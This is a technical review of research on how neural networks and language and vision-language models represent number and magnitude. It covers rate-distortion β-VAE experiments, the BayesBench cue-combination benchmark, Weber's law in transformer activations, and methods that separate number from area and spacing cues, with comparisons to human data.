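These experiments did not measure how much information the networks could store. Testolin and Zorzi describe an earlier attempt to simulate typical and impaired development by changing the number of units, but that number does not show how much information each unit carries. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of information directly in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*.

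They took their framework from *rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed to study message compression. The *rate*, R, is the average amount of information that a compressed code carries about the original. The *distortion*, D, is the average error in the reconstruction. A lower rate generally means more distortion, and the theory is used to find the smallest distortion possible when the rate cannot exceed a capacity C.

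For pictures, nobody can usually solve this problem exactly. A *β-VAE*, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable limit on its code, gives an approximate solution. D'Amato and colleagues trained theirs to minimize

L = E[−log p(x|z)] + β · | KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C |,

where x is the picture and z is its code, a list of 256 numbers. The parts work as follows:

- **q(z|x)** is the encoder, which gives each picture a range of possible codes, and **p(x|z)** is the decoder.
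- **The first term, E[−log p(x|z)],** is the reconstruction error, averaged over the codes that the encoder might produce. If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve, this amounts to the squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. It stands for the distortion.
- **The KL term** measures how far the codes for this picture depart from p(z), a standard bell curve that is the same for all pictures. If the encoder always returned p(z), the code would contain nothing about the picture and this term would be zero. It stands for the rate.
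- **C** is the target capacity in nats, and **β** determines how heavily the model pays for missing it.

The KL term for a single number in the code, with mean m and standard deviation s, is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). If the encoder gives a number a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the term is 3.8 nats. A capacity of 50 nats allows an average of about 0.2 nats for each of the 256 numbers, so most of them have to stay close to pure noise.

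The vertical bars mean that the model is penalized for using too little capacity as well as too much. Without them, the decoder might learn to ignore the code, and the rate would drop to zero.

D'Amato and colleagues trained models at 14 capacities, from 50 to 5,000 nats. To choose this range, they estimated how much information an exact description of the most complicated pictures, which contained 50 black squares, would need. The position and size of one square take about 13.18 nats, so 50 squares take 659. The order of the squares does not matter, which saves ln(50!), or about 148 nats, and leaves about 511. Neural networks use their codes less efficiently than an ideal description would, so the researchers set the upper limit far above this estimate.

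The capacity is only an upper limit on the information in the code. D'Amato and colleagues show that the KL term equals the information about the picture plus a second quantity, which measures how far the codes as a whole differ from the standard bell curve. A code cannot hold 5,000 nats of information about a picture that contains only about 511, so most of the KL term at the highest setting must be this second quantity. The models' order from low to high capacity is still meaningful, but a code at 5,000 nats does not hold ten times as much information about the picture as a code at 500.

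### What capacity does to number

The training set had 50,000 pictures, each 256 by 256 pixels and containing 1 to 50 squares. The squares in a picture differed in size, but their total area was about the same in every picture. After training, D'Amato and colleagues froze each model and trained two linear readouts on its codes, using 25,000 new labelled pictures. One readout estimated the number of squares, and the other classified pictures by whether they had more than 25.

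As a control, they trained models with a third term in the objective, which penalized errors in a linear estimate of the number. These models therefore learned from labels as well as pictures. The table gives the results at the lowest and highest capacity.

| Model | Average error in estimated number | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 nats, no labels | 5.08 | 0.39 |
| 50 nats, with labels | 3.70 | 0.25 |
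| 5,000 nats, no labels | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 nats, with labels | 0.80 | 0.05 |

For comparison, someone who answered "25" to every picture would have an average error of 12.5.

The Weber fraction, w, comes from the formula

P("more than 25") = Φ((ln N − c) / w),

where N is the number of squares and c is the logarithm of the boundary between "fewer" and "more". If the boundary is at 25, a picture with 30 squares gets the correct answer 95% of the time with w = 0.11, and 68% of the time with w = 0.39. This formula contains one noisy estimate and a fixed boundary, while the one given earlier for comparing two displays contains two noisy estimates. For the same accuracy, the two-display formula would give about 0.08 instead of 0.11, so a comparison with people is fair only if both values come from the same formula.

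Between the two extremes, both measures improved steadily, with smaller and smaller gains. A power function plus a constant fitted the results well. Because it has three adjustable values and was fitted to 14 capacities, the fit describes the trend but is not strong evidence for an exact law.

Models with little capacity also underestimated large sets. D'Amato and colleagues compare this with people, who underestimate large numbers when a display is brief. But part of the effect may come from the readout, because a linear regression with incomplete information pulls its estimates towards the average of its training data, here 25.5. If a code accounted for 80% of the variation in number, the average estimate for 50 squares would be about 45, regardless of why the other 20% was missing. The underestimation is therefore weaker evidence of a human-like code than the improvement in the Weber fraction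 is.

Capacity seems to matter more than supervision. Raising capacity from 50 to 5,000 nats reduced the error by about 3 squares with or without labels, while adding labels reduced it by 1.4 squares at 50 nats and 0.9 at 5,000. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that limited capacity is the main reason for the poor performance at 50 nats.

Limited capacity can't be the only reason for these errors, because number needs very little of it. Storing a number from 1 to 50 exactly takes at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats, which is less than a twelfth of a 50-nat code. Yet even with labels, the 50-nat model missed the right number by 3.70 on average. Its objective also rewarded accurate pixels, so most of the capacity presumably went to the position and size of the squares. This is a problem for the idea that number is a useful summary, because a short summary should be most useful when capacity is scarce,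 and that is when the unlabelled model represented number worst.

The human-like pattern of errors did not depend on limited capacity either. In the 5,000-nat model, the average error still rose with the number of squares (correlation 0.98), although the capacity was about ten times the estimated requirement and all numbers were equally common in training. D'Amato and colleagues themselves say that Weber's law can emerge without a specific capacity limit. In their experiments, capacity affects how precise the number code is but does not explain why errors grow with number.

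### Were the tests too close to the training images?

Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, had objected that Stoianov and Zorzi's 2012 experiment tested the network on objects that matched the training objects in shape, colour and orientation and stayed within the same range of sizes. The objection applies to this whole line of research, because a network that has learned the statistics of its training images should do well on more images of the same kind, so its success would not show that it had an abstract idea of number.

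The objection is partly mistaken. Stoianov and Zorzi used four additional test sets, including one in which the objects varied in shape, size and orientation. The Weber fraction on that set was 0.14, slightly better than on the main test. It was between 0.13 and 0.17 on the other three, which had objects of a fixed size, a constant total area or two levels of density. But all the pictures were black and white, and the tests did not go far beyond the sizes in the training images.

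Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test on a different kind of network. They trained a convolutional classifier on labeled pictures to identify the number of white circles, from one to six, on a black background. It was almost perfect on new pictures of the same kind. They then tested it on altered pictures without further training. The table gives the average accuracy across the six numbers, where guessing would give 17%.

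| Change to the test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Circle sizes vary 50% more | 86% |
| Squares instead of circles | 76% |
| Triangles instead of circles | 45% |
| Black circles on white | 42% |
| Rings instead of solid circles | 22% |

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the network by training it on the outlines of many different shapes. This solved the problems with colour and with solid and hollow objects, but the network underestimated the number of objects when they were enlarged by half and overestimated it when they were halved in size. The researchers suspect that it had learned to use the length of outline per object. They had kept the total outline length similar for all numbers, so objects in larger sets had shorter outlines on average. Equalizing the outline length per object instead would have made the total increase with number, so they conclude that no choice of training pictures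 can remove both clues.

D'Amato and colleagues' training pictures have the same property, because the total area is constant and so the average square gets smaller as the number increases. Their new test pictures broke this link. In one set, all the squares in a picture had the same size, with sides of 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 pixels. The two smallest sizes are below the training range of roughly 10 to 100 pixels. In another set, the squares lay inside a circle with a radius between 65 and 150 pixels. The researchers kept the encoders frozen and trained only the readouts on the new pictures.

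| Test pictures | Error, 5,000 nats | Weber fraction, 5,000 nats | Error, 50 nats | Weber fraction, 50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.71 | 0.11 | 5.08 | 0.39 |
| Squares of 4 pixels | 2.09 | 0.13 | 11.07 | 0.93 |
| Squares of 20 pixels | 2.65 | 0.16 | 6.18 | 0.60 |
| Circle with a radius of 65 pixels | 1.78 | 0.11 | 4.54 | 0.34 |
| Circle with a radius of 150 pixels | 2.30 | 0.11 | 4.18 | 0.27 |

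The low-capacity model's judgments of number depended on the size of the squares. With squares of 4 pixels, its boundary between "fewer than 25" and "more than 25" was at 56 squares, so even a picture with 50 squares would get the answer "more" less than half the time. With squares of 20 pixels, the boundary was at 17. The high-capacity model's boundary stayed between 24 and 27 for all sizes.

The test with circular fields is less demanding. The low-capacity model did better on it than on familiar kinds of pictures, probably because the squares were all the same size, so the amount of black increased with the number of squares.

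Another test set contained dots instead of squares. The high-capacity model had an average error of 1.12 and a Weber fraction of 0.12 on these pictures, so its code also worked for another shape. The number of dots covered a narrower range, from 7 to 28, which may have helped keep the average error low.

These results answer the objection for the encoder, at least for the sizes, arrangements and shapes that the researchers tried. The encoder had never received such pictures, yet a linear readout could still extract number from its codes. The results do not answer the objection for the whole system, because D'Amato and colleagues retrained the readouts with labels for each new set, whereas Wu and colleagues tested their classifier unchanged. The retrained readout might weigh the 256 numbers in the code quite differently for small squares and scattered dots than for the original pictures. To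 meet the stricter test, the readout from the original pictures would have to work on the new ones without retraining.

D'Amato and colleagues ran one test without retraining the readouts. They passed pictures through the model, fed the reconstructions back in and applied the existing readouts, which were about as accurate as before. This is good evidence that the reconstructions preserve number, but it doesn't test the readouts on a new kind of picture, because the reconstructions were of familiar pictures.

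In *The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts*, Testolin (2020) asked whether learning without labels can fully separate number from quantities such as size, and whether generative models can handle numbers absent from training. The 2025 study makes progress on the first question but does not address the second, because all its test numbers lay between 1 and 50, as in training.

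### Comparing the models with people

D'Amato and colleagues also gave their models the pairs of dot pictures that Testolin and colleagues had shown to people. A linear readout received the codes of both pictures and had to choose the one with more dots. The researchers then estimated how much the ratios of number, dot size and spacing influenced each choice. They had the same kind of estimates for each person.

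The more capacity a model had, the more its choices depended on number. Models with 300 to 1,000 nats covered the range of the human participants. Below that range, size influenced the models more than it influenced people, and above it, size and spacing influenced the models less. Capacity did not change how much spacing influenced the models. The 1,000-nat model had a Weber fraction of 0.14, similar to that of human adults.

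D'Amato and colleagues suggest that differences in capacity could explain why some people estimate numbers better than others, and perhaps why people with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with arithmetic, are often worse at it. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit others. For example, adding random noise to a single model's codes might also make its answers less precise and produce a range of performance similar to that of humans. Evidence that capacity is responsible would have to come from measuring it in people separately from their number estimates. D'Amato and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which people's performance on a spatial memory task predicted how well they estimated numbers.

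### Decoding, using and generating number

The claim that a model "represents number" can mean that a readout can decode number from its code, that the model itself uses number, or that it can generate a requested number of objects. The evidence is much stronger for decoding than for the other two.

A code that is good enough to redraw a picture always contains the number of objects in some form, because anyone could redraw the picture and count. A complicated readout might do this counting itself, so D'Amato and colleagues used linear readouts, which can only add up the values in the code with different weights. Their results, and those of Stoianov and Zorzi, are strong evidence that number is available in a simple form. The experiment with pairs of dot pictures is the same kind of evidence, because although it separates number from size and spacing, the readout that made the choices had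 learned from labels to pick the larger number.

These models output pictures, so a model uses number only if the pictures it produces depend on it. Stoianov and Zorzi came closest to showing this when they traced how the numerosity detectors compute their response. They also found that a readout could compare numbers using the detectors alone. But a unit can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. A direct test would change the activity related to number and check whether the reconstruction gains or loses objects while their size and arrangement stay the same. D'Amato and colleagues do not report such a test.

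They tested generation with the 5,000-nat model. For each number from 1 to 50, they collected the codes of training pictures with that many squares and fitted a mixture of 28 bell curves to them. They drew 100 new codes from each mixture, and the decoder turned these into pictures. A program counted the separate black regions in each picture. The model was very accurate for small numbers, but for large ones it usually drew fewer squares than requested.

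The researchers chose the number of bell curves and the threshold for black pixels that gave the best overall score, so the accuracy is probably somewhat inflated. The threshold could also contribute to the shortage of squares, because the program ignores squares that are too faint and counts two touching squares as one.

More importantly, the researchers found the right codes for the model by using labels to sort them by number. Each new code also contained the positions and sizes typical of pictures with that number, so the experiment does not show that the model can vary number independently of position and size. It does support the claim that the decoder can draw new pictures with a small requested number of squares once someone has located the right codes. The models of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, generated their pictures without such guidance.

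## Averaging and magnitude tests on language and vision-language models

Experimenters can choose the test items for a large pretrained model, but not its training data. In a magnitude task, such as estimating the length of a line, the correct answer is a single number, and the experimenter decides how the lengths vary from one trial to the next. If the answers lean towards the middle of the range, that bias is a clue to how the model arrives at them. The model may have acquired the bias in training, or earlier examples in the same prompt may have produced it.

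### Judging a set without its members

In Ariely's *Seeing Sets*, the classic experiment on ensemble judgement, two observers judged the average size of the spots in a display and also tried to recognise individual spots. Each display contained 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots in four sizes. When each size was 1.4 times the next smaller one, the thresholds for judging the average (the standard deviation of the fitted psychometric function) were 6% to 12% of the spot size. They were 4% to 6% when neighbouring sizes differed by only 5%. The thresholds did not rise with the number of spots.

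In the membership task, observers saw two test spots and picked the one that had been in the set. They did barely better than chance, although the two spots differed by at least 18%, about three times the difference they could detect between one spot and a set of identical spots. In a yes-or-no version, they said "yes" less often to spots outside the set's range, which showed that they had some idea of that range.

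Accurate judgments of an average don't by themselves show that people store a summary, because averaging cancels errors. Someone who misjudges each of 16 spots by 12%, independently, misjudges their average by only 12/√16, or 3%. Ariely therefore simulated an observer that perceives every spot with the same percentage error. An error of 12% reproduced the results for averages, but the membership results required 40%, so no single level of error explained both.

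Chong and Treisman (2003), in *Representation of statistical properties*, showed five people two groups of 12 circles side by side for 200 milliseconds. The participants chose the group with the larger average diameter 75% of the time when the averages differed by 6% to 8%. They did about as well when comparing two single circles.

Psychologists still dispute what people do in such tasks. In *Better than average*, Myczek and Simons (2008) argued that attention to a few circles could explain the results without any special averaging process, and Chong, Joo and colleagues (2008) replied in defence of averaging. The objection has some force against Chong and Treisman's first experiment, because one group was in effect a slightly enlarged version of the other, so people could have answered correctly by comparing the largest circle on each side. But Chong and Treisman also compared groups with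 different distributions of sizes, where that shortcut is less reliable, and people did only slightly worse. Lee, Baek and Chong (2016) ruled out another shortcut, dividing the total area by the number of circles, by showing that people's judgements of area and number did not predict their judgements of average size.

There is also evidence that people keep more than an average. *Probabilistic representations as building blocks for higher-level vision* (Chetverikov and Kristjánsson, 2022) reviews experiments in which people searched for an odd item among distractors whose colours or orientations followed a chosen distribution. Their later search times matched the shape of that distribution, even when it had two peaks. People who kept only an average and a variance would not show this pattern.

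### Does a model keep the items or a summary?

An experimenter could give a vision-language model both of Ariely's tests on the same pictures and, as Ariely did, estimate how much error per circle each task implies. If one level of error fits both tasks, the model may have a noisy record of every circle. If the membership task implies much more error than the average task, the model has lost information about individual circles at some stage but kept information about their average.

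The comparison with people would be inexact because a person sees the display for only half a second, whereas the model's encoding of the image remains available while it produces the answer. A failure on the membership task would therefore suggest a problem with the image encoder, or with how the language model uses the encoder's output, rather than forgetting. If the lengths are listed in a text prompt, the membership task is trivial because the model can look up every item.

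The experimenter would also have to say which average counts as correct. Two circles with diameters of 2 and 4 have an average diameter of 3, but a circle with their average area has a diameter of 3.16. In a preliminary test by Chong and Treisman, people's answers fell between the two averages. A third display could test whether a model is sensitive to the shape of the distribution. The sizes 2, 2, 4 and 4 have the same average as 1.6, 3, 3 and 4.4, and almost the same spread, so a model that kept only those two statistics could hardly distinguish the sets.

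A limited search found no published study that gives a generative or vision-language model this pair of tasks, or that directly measures its judgement of average size, average orientation or variance. Human research is much broader. *Science in a Blink* (2024) lists average size, orientation, position, colour and the emotion of a crowd of faces among the things people can judge quickly. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) applies ensemble perception to AI-generated images, but tests the people who choose among them. In the share-of-red experiment, generators trained on 30% and 40% red mostly drew 35%, but that is an average across training images, not across the items in one picture.

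### Central tendency and the weighting of evidence

Researchers have done more with single magnitudes. People who estimate a series of lengths tend to overestimate the short ones and underestimate the long ones. This *central tendency* can make their estimates more accurate overall. When measurements are noisy, an unusually long reading is probably too long, so it makes sense to move it towards the average. If both the lengths and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate is

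estimate = w × measurement + (1 − w) × average of past stimuli,

where

w = variance of the stimuli / (variance of the stimuli + variance of the measurement noise).

Suppose the lines have an average length of 20 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and the observer's measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm. Then w = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, and the observer estimates a line measured at 28 cm to be 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 20 = 26.4 cm. Over many lines, this reduces the average squared error from 4 to 3.2 cm². If blur doubles the noise to 4 cm, w drops to 0.5 and the estimate becomes 24 cm.

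The same reasoning applies to two sources of evidence about one quantity. Each source, or *cue*, should get a weight proportional to its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose a text gives a distance estimate of 10 with a variance of 1, and a picture gives 16 with a variance of 4. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the combined estimate is 11.2. If the two errors are independent, the variance of this estimate is 0.8, lower than that of either cue alone. Equal weights would give 13 with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the text alone.

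An observer whose answers lean towards the average may not be doing this calculation. For a fixed w, the first formula gives a straight line, but so does a simple rule that moves every answer part of the way towards a fixed number. A better test is whether w changes in the right direction when the experimenter changes the noise.

### BayesBench

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, built such tests into a benchmark called BayesBench. It has four tasks:

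- **Marker location:** where a marker lies on a line, from 0 to 1.
- **Line ratio:** the length of the shorter of two lines divided by the longer.
- **Maze distance:** the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path.
- **Duration:** how long a conversation lasted, judged from its transcript.

The first three tasks are presented as text, as an image or as both. In the two line tasks, the text version is a drawing made of typed characters. Ma and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. They turned off extended reasoning where they could, but for GPT-5 Mini they could only set it to the lowest level.

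Each task had three sessions, with short, medium and long magnitudes. Their ranges overlapped, so answers to the same stimulus can be compared across sessions. If estimates are pulled toward the session's average, the same line should get a lower estimate among short lines than among long ones. A fixed preference from training would shift the estimate in the same direction in every session.

BayesBench scores accuracy, how efficiently a model combines text and image, and what Ma and colleagues call *Bayesian consistency*. To measure consistency, they made five changes that should each raise the weight on the average, 1 − w. They blurred the images by a constant amount, increased the blur over the session, gave the model a longer history of trials, stated the range of recent values, or told the model that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer. For each change,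 a model scores +1 if the weight stays the same or rises and −1 if it falls, for a maximum of 5 per task. It scores 0 if the weight exceeds 0.9, because its answers then hardly depend on the stimulus.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker location | Maze distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
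| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the weight rose or fell at random in all 15 comparisons, the total would have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √15, or 3.9. The four lowest totals are therefore no evidence of consistency, while the top two are hard to attribute to chance. Even a high score can be misleading. An unchanged weight counts as +1, so a model that never gives the average any weight gets the maximum score. A shift after the instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer may also only mean that the model followed the instruction.

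The strongest models were at least as accurate as a small group of people who took the tasks online. More accurate models generally also showed stronger signs of Bayesian behaviour, but GPT-5 Mini combined its evidence poorly. On the maze task, its error with the text was 1% of the error from always giving the middle of the range, and its error with the image was 20%. If these are the standard deviations of independent errors, the image should get a weight of about 0.25%. Equal weights would produce an error of about 10%, ten times that of the text alone. Ma and colleagues report that the image still influenced GPT-5 Mini's combined answers when it should have had almost no effect. This failure is easy to miss in a benchmark that only measures accuracy, and it would matter wherever a model receives precise text with a poor image.

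Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall score. It was most accurate when given both inputs on all three tasks, and was more accurate than the reliability-weighted average of its separate answers. This is possible because that average is only the best *linear* combination of the answers. A model given both inputs at once can use one to interpret the other, which no weighted average of two separate answers can reproduce.

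The regularities in BayesBench come from both training and the prompt. The prompt supplies the average through earlier stimuli and the model's own answers to them. The general tendency to use this history must come from training, since the prompts in the basic condition don't ask for it. When Ma and colleagues stated a misleading range, errors grew, which confirms that information in the prompt can change the answers. But the shortest history they tested was three trials. A condition with no history would show how much of the lean towards the centre remains without examples. It would also rule out the possibility that a model stays close to its own previous answers whatever the stimuli were.

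Changing the wording of a prompt can further separate the two sources. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave mostly low ratings, so they wrote a second prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale. The new ratings were more spread out, but they correlated at 0.92 with the first set, and the maps that the researchers built from the order of the ratings were nearly identical. The second prompt changed how the model used the scale, while the relations among the rocks presumably came from training. Central tendency depends partly on how a model uses a scale, so it may be among the findings most sensitive to wording.

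### Weber's law inside and outside the model

The prompt matters less when researchers look at a model's internal activity. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. One test measured how far apart the models' internal representations of different numbers are, and another checked whether the models could tell which of two quantities is larger.

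For the first test, Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences such as "The number 40 is a quantity" and recorded the activity at each layer as the model's code for the number. On an evenly spaced scale, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 101, while on a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 100 and 200. The logarithmic scale fitted the codes better in both main models, Llama and Mistral, at all 16 layers in the upper half of the network. In Llama's best layers, the distances between number codes had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with distances on the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 with those on the even scale. The logarithmic scale also fitted better for durations and physical distances. A third model, Qwen, showed the same pattern.

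This regularity comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The sentences contain no examples to imitate, and a version of Llama without *instruction tuning*, the later training on following requests, had an equally logarithmic code (0.95, against 0.94 with tuning).

Behaviour was less regular. The main task compared quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

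| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |
| Llama | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |

Cacioli describes the values for Llama and Qwen as within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the intervals are too wide to confirm this. Llama's accuracy also rose much more slowly than a human Weber fraction implies. It was 75% when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% when it was three times as large. By the formula for comparing two noisy estimates, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would score about 57% and 99.9%. One possible reason for this slower rise is that Llama often converts "three dozen" to 36 exactly and sometimes misreads an expression altogether, neither of which resembles a noisy sense of quantity.

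Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. When comparing plain digits, it was right exactly half the time because it chose by position. The untuned Llama also scored 50% on the main task. A logarithmic code is therefore not sufficient for correct comparisons, and Cacioli attributes the difference to instruction tuning. Prompt format also had a large effect. Accuracy was 50% with the format Cacioli had planned, and the results above come from prompts with labelled options and each model's standard chat format. Those prompts contain no worked examples either, so Llama and Qwen must have already learned the ratio effect, although it appears only with a suitable prompt.

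Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their codes for both were logarithmic. But the questions mixed units, such as seconds and hours, and the models' codes for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" differed, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this case but did not run it. The mixed units also weaken the evidence that the codes are logarithmic. Durations in seconds are nearly always shorter than those in hours, so a code that only grouped phrases by unit would look partly logarithmic.

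To test whether the models use the number code, Cacioli changed their activity along the direction that best predicted the logarithm of the number. In an early layer of Llama, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as changes in random directions did. In a late layer, where the code was most clearly logarithmic, it had only 1.2 times the effect of random changes. The comparisons apparently don't depend on the most clearly logarithmic code. But with 4,096 measurements for only 26 numbers, many directions predict the logarithm perfectly, so the one tested may not be the one the model uses. A late layer might also use number in a way that a change along one direction cannot reveal.

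Cacioli attributes the logarithmic code to small numbers being much more common in text. In 500,000 web documents, a number's frequency was roughly proportional to n^(−0.77), so 100 would appear about a sixth as often as 10. An efficient code represents common values most precisely, so it spreads out small numbers and crowds large ones together. On this account, the statistics of the data could produce the code without biological limits on capacity. Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational. A direct test would be to train a model on data in which all numbers are equally common.

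### Accuracy and human-like grouping

Gestalt psychologists studied how people organise separate marks into wholes, such as by grouping dots of the same colour. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on such tasks and compared the results with published data from people. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers but do not answer questions. The other 30 were vision-language models, 23 of them commercial. In two tasks, the models picked the odd one out of three colours or three objects. In the others, they counted the colours in a scatterplot or named an object from its black silhouette.

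Only the silhouettes allow a full comparison of accuracy with human-likeness, because each image has a correct answer and ten people's individual responses. For the odd-one-out tasks, the typical human choice *is* the correct answer. Athreya and Malladi measured whether a model fails on the same silhouettes as people do with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often model and person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree in this sense on 90.5% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47. The average for pairs of people was 0.49.

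Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human average of 71.9%, but only four of these reached the human level of κ. SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, was right 83.8% of the time and had a κ of 0.37. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate, at 77.5%, but had the highest κ, 0.59. Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38, so more accurate models tended to be slightly more human-like, but accuracy was a poor predictor of κ.

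The test used only 80 silhouettes, so the counts of 34 and four are uncertain. Only about a dozen of the 34 models have a 95% interval for accuracy that lies wholly above the human average. Of the four models with a human-level κ, only GPT-5.4 Pro has such an interval, and its κ of 0.493 is almost equal to the human level of 0.489. The results support a broad mismatch between accuracy and κ better than they support the ranking of particular models. Athreya and Malladi also use the silhouettes to represent *closure*, the Gestalt principle of completing a broken shape, but a filled silhouette has a complete outline, so recognising it is at best an indirect test of closure.

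Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another, with rank correlations between tasks from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the encoders, DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, agreed best with people about colours, while CLIP, which learned from captioned images, agreed best about objects. Encoders take no prompt, so these patterns reflect their training and the experimenters' readout. The vision-language models received one fixed question per task and no examples, so their behaviour is also learned. But because each question had only one wording, it is unknown how much a different wording would have changed the answers.

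Counting colours is the task closest to ensemble perception. People can separate only about 6 to 12 colours in a display at once. Athreya and Malladi looked for a drop in the models' accuracy around that number and found none in any model family. Among the commercial models, each tested on 40 scatterplots, accuracy ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 75% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

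## Whether the model tracks number, and what a human-like error pattern shows

A model can make the same errors as people while tracking a property of the pictures other than number, or while tracking number by a different process. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly although the two work in entirely different ways. Similarly, a network could predict human answers perfectly and still be a poor model of human vision.

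Bowers and colleagues mainly criticize the practice of ranking networks by how well they predict people's answers or brain activity over large collections of photographs. Brain-Score, a ranking of this kind, draws on experiments that varied the size, position and orientation of objects, but it averages over all these conditions, so the score doesn't show which features of the pictures produced the match. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments instead, in which the researcher changes one property to test a hypothesis. They also want *severe* tests, which a model is very likely to fail if it is wrong.

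Many dot experiments, though controlled, are not severe tests of whether a model tracks number. Any system that registers the amount of something in a picture, whether dots, black ink or outline, will tend to find comparing 10 dots with 20 easier than comparing 18 with 20. *Gloss perception* makes the general point that countless different models could match people's overall performance on a task. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, a reply to Bowers and colleagues, argue that networks' strategies become less like people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. The Gestalt study also found that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it fails on the same pictures as people.

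### Why one set of pictures cannot isolate number

Eight dots with a radius of 4 pixels cover 402 square pixels, half the area of sixteen dots of the same size, so an observer could pick the set with more dots by area alone. Shrinking the sixteen dots to a radius of 2.83 pixels makes the areas equal, but their outlines then total 284 pixels, against 201 for the eight. Shrinking them to a radius of 2 pixels makes the total outlines equal, but the sixteen dots then cover only half the area of the eight.

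No other radius solves the problem, because for dots of equal size

number = (total outline)² / (4π × total area).

If all the dots in a display are the same size, their total area and total outline length determine their number. Mixing sizes allows the number to change while both totals stay the same, but it also introduces a new cue. One dot with a radius of 9.75 and fifteen with a radius of 1.48 have the same total area and outline length as the eight original dots, but anyone could tell the two displays apart by the one huge dot. Arrangement is also hard to control, because number equals density times the area of the field, so changing the number must change at least one of them.

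Experimenters therefore use several sets of pictures, each with different controls. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the three sets that Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder used in 2019. The first contained dots of random size and spacing. The second kept total area and density the same for all numbers. The third used different shapes, but the *convex hull*, the smallest outline that encloses the whole group, always had the same area. A model that relied on area would do well on the first set and badly on the second. This comparison doesn't work if the experimenter trains a new readout for each set, as in the β-VAE tests, because each readout could rely on a different clue.

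Another remedy is the *incongruent trial*, a pair of displays in which the one with more dots has, for example, less total area. If the model does worse on these pairs than on congruent ones, area influences its answers. But each kind of incongruent trial tests only one cue other than number, and a model may combine several.

### Measuring several influences at once

DeWind and colleagues (2015) developed a method that separates the influences statistically, and Testolin and colleagues used it in their comparison of people and networks. Each display has three coordinates that vary independently:

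- **Number:** how many dots there are.
- **Size:** the area of one dot multiplied by the total area of the dots.
- **Spacing:** the area of the field multiplied by the field area per dot.

If the number doubles while Size stays the same, each dot loses about 29% of its area and the total area grows by about 41%. Area still changes with number, but across many pairs the three coordinates are uncorrelated, so a regression can estimate how much each one affects the choice:

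P(right) = ½ + (1 − γ) · [Φ(β₀ + β_N log₂ r_N + β_Z log₂ r_Z + β_P log₂ r_P) − ½].

Here r_N, r_Z and r_P are the ratios of number, Size and Spacing between the right and left displays, β₀ is a preference for one side, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.01, allows for lapses of attention. With equal Size, an observer with β_N = 3, β_Z = 0.5 and no other biases who compares 16 dots on the right with 12 on the left is correct 89% of the time. Accuracy rises to 95% if Size is twice as large on the right and drops to 77% if it is half as large.

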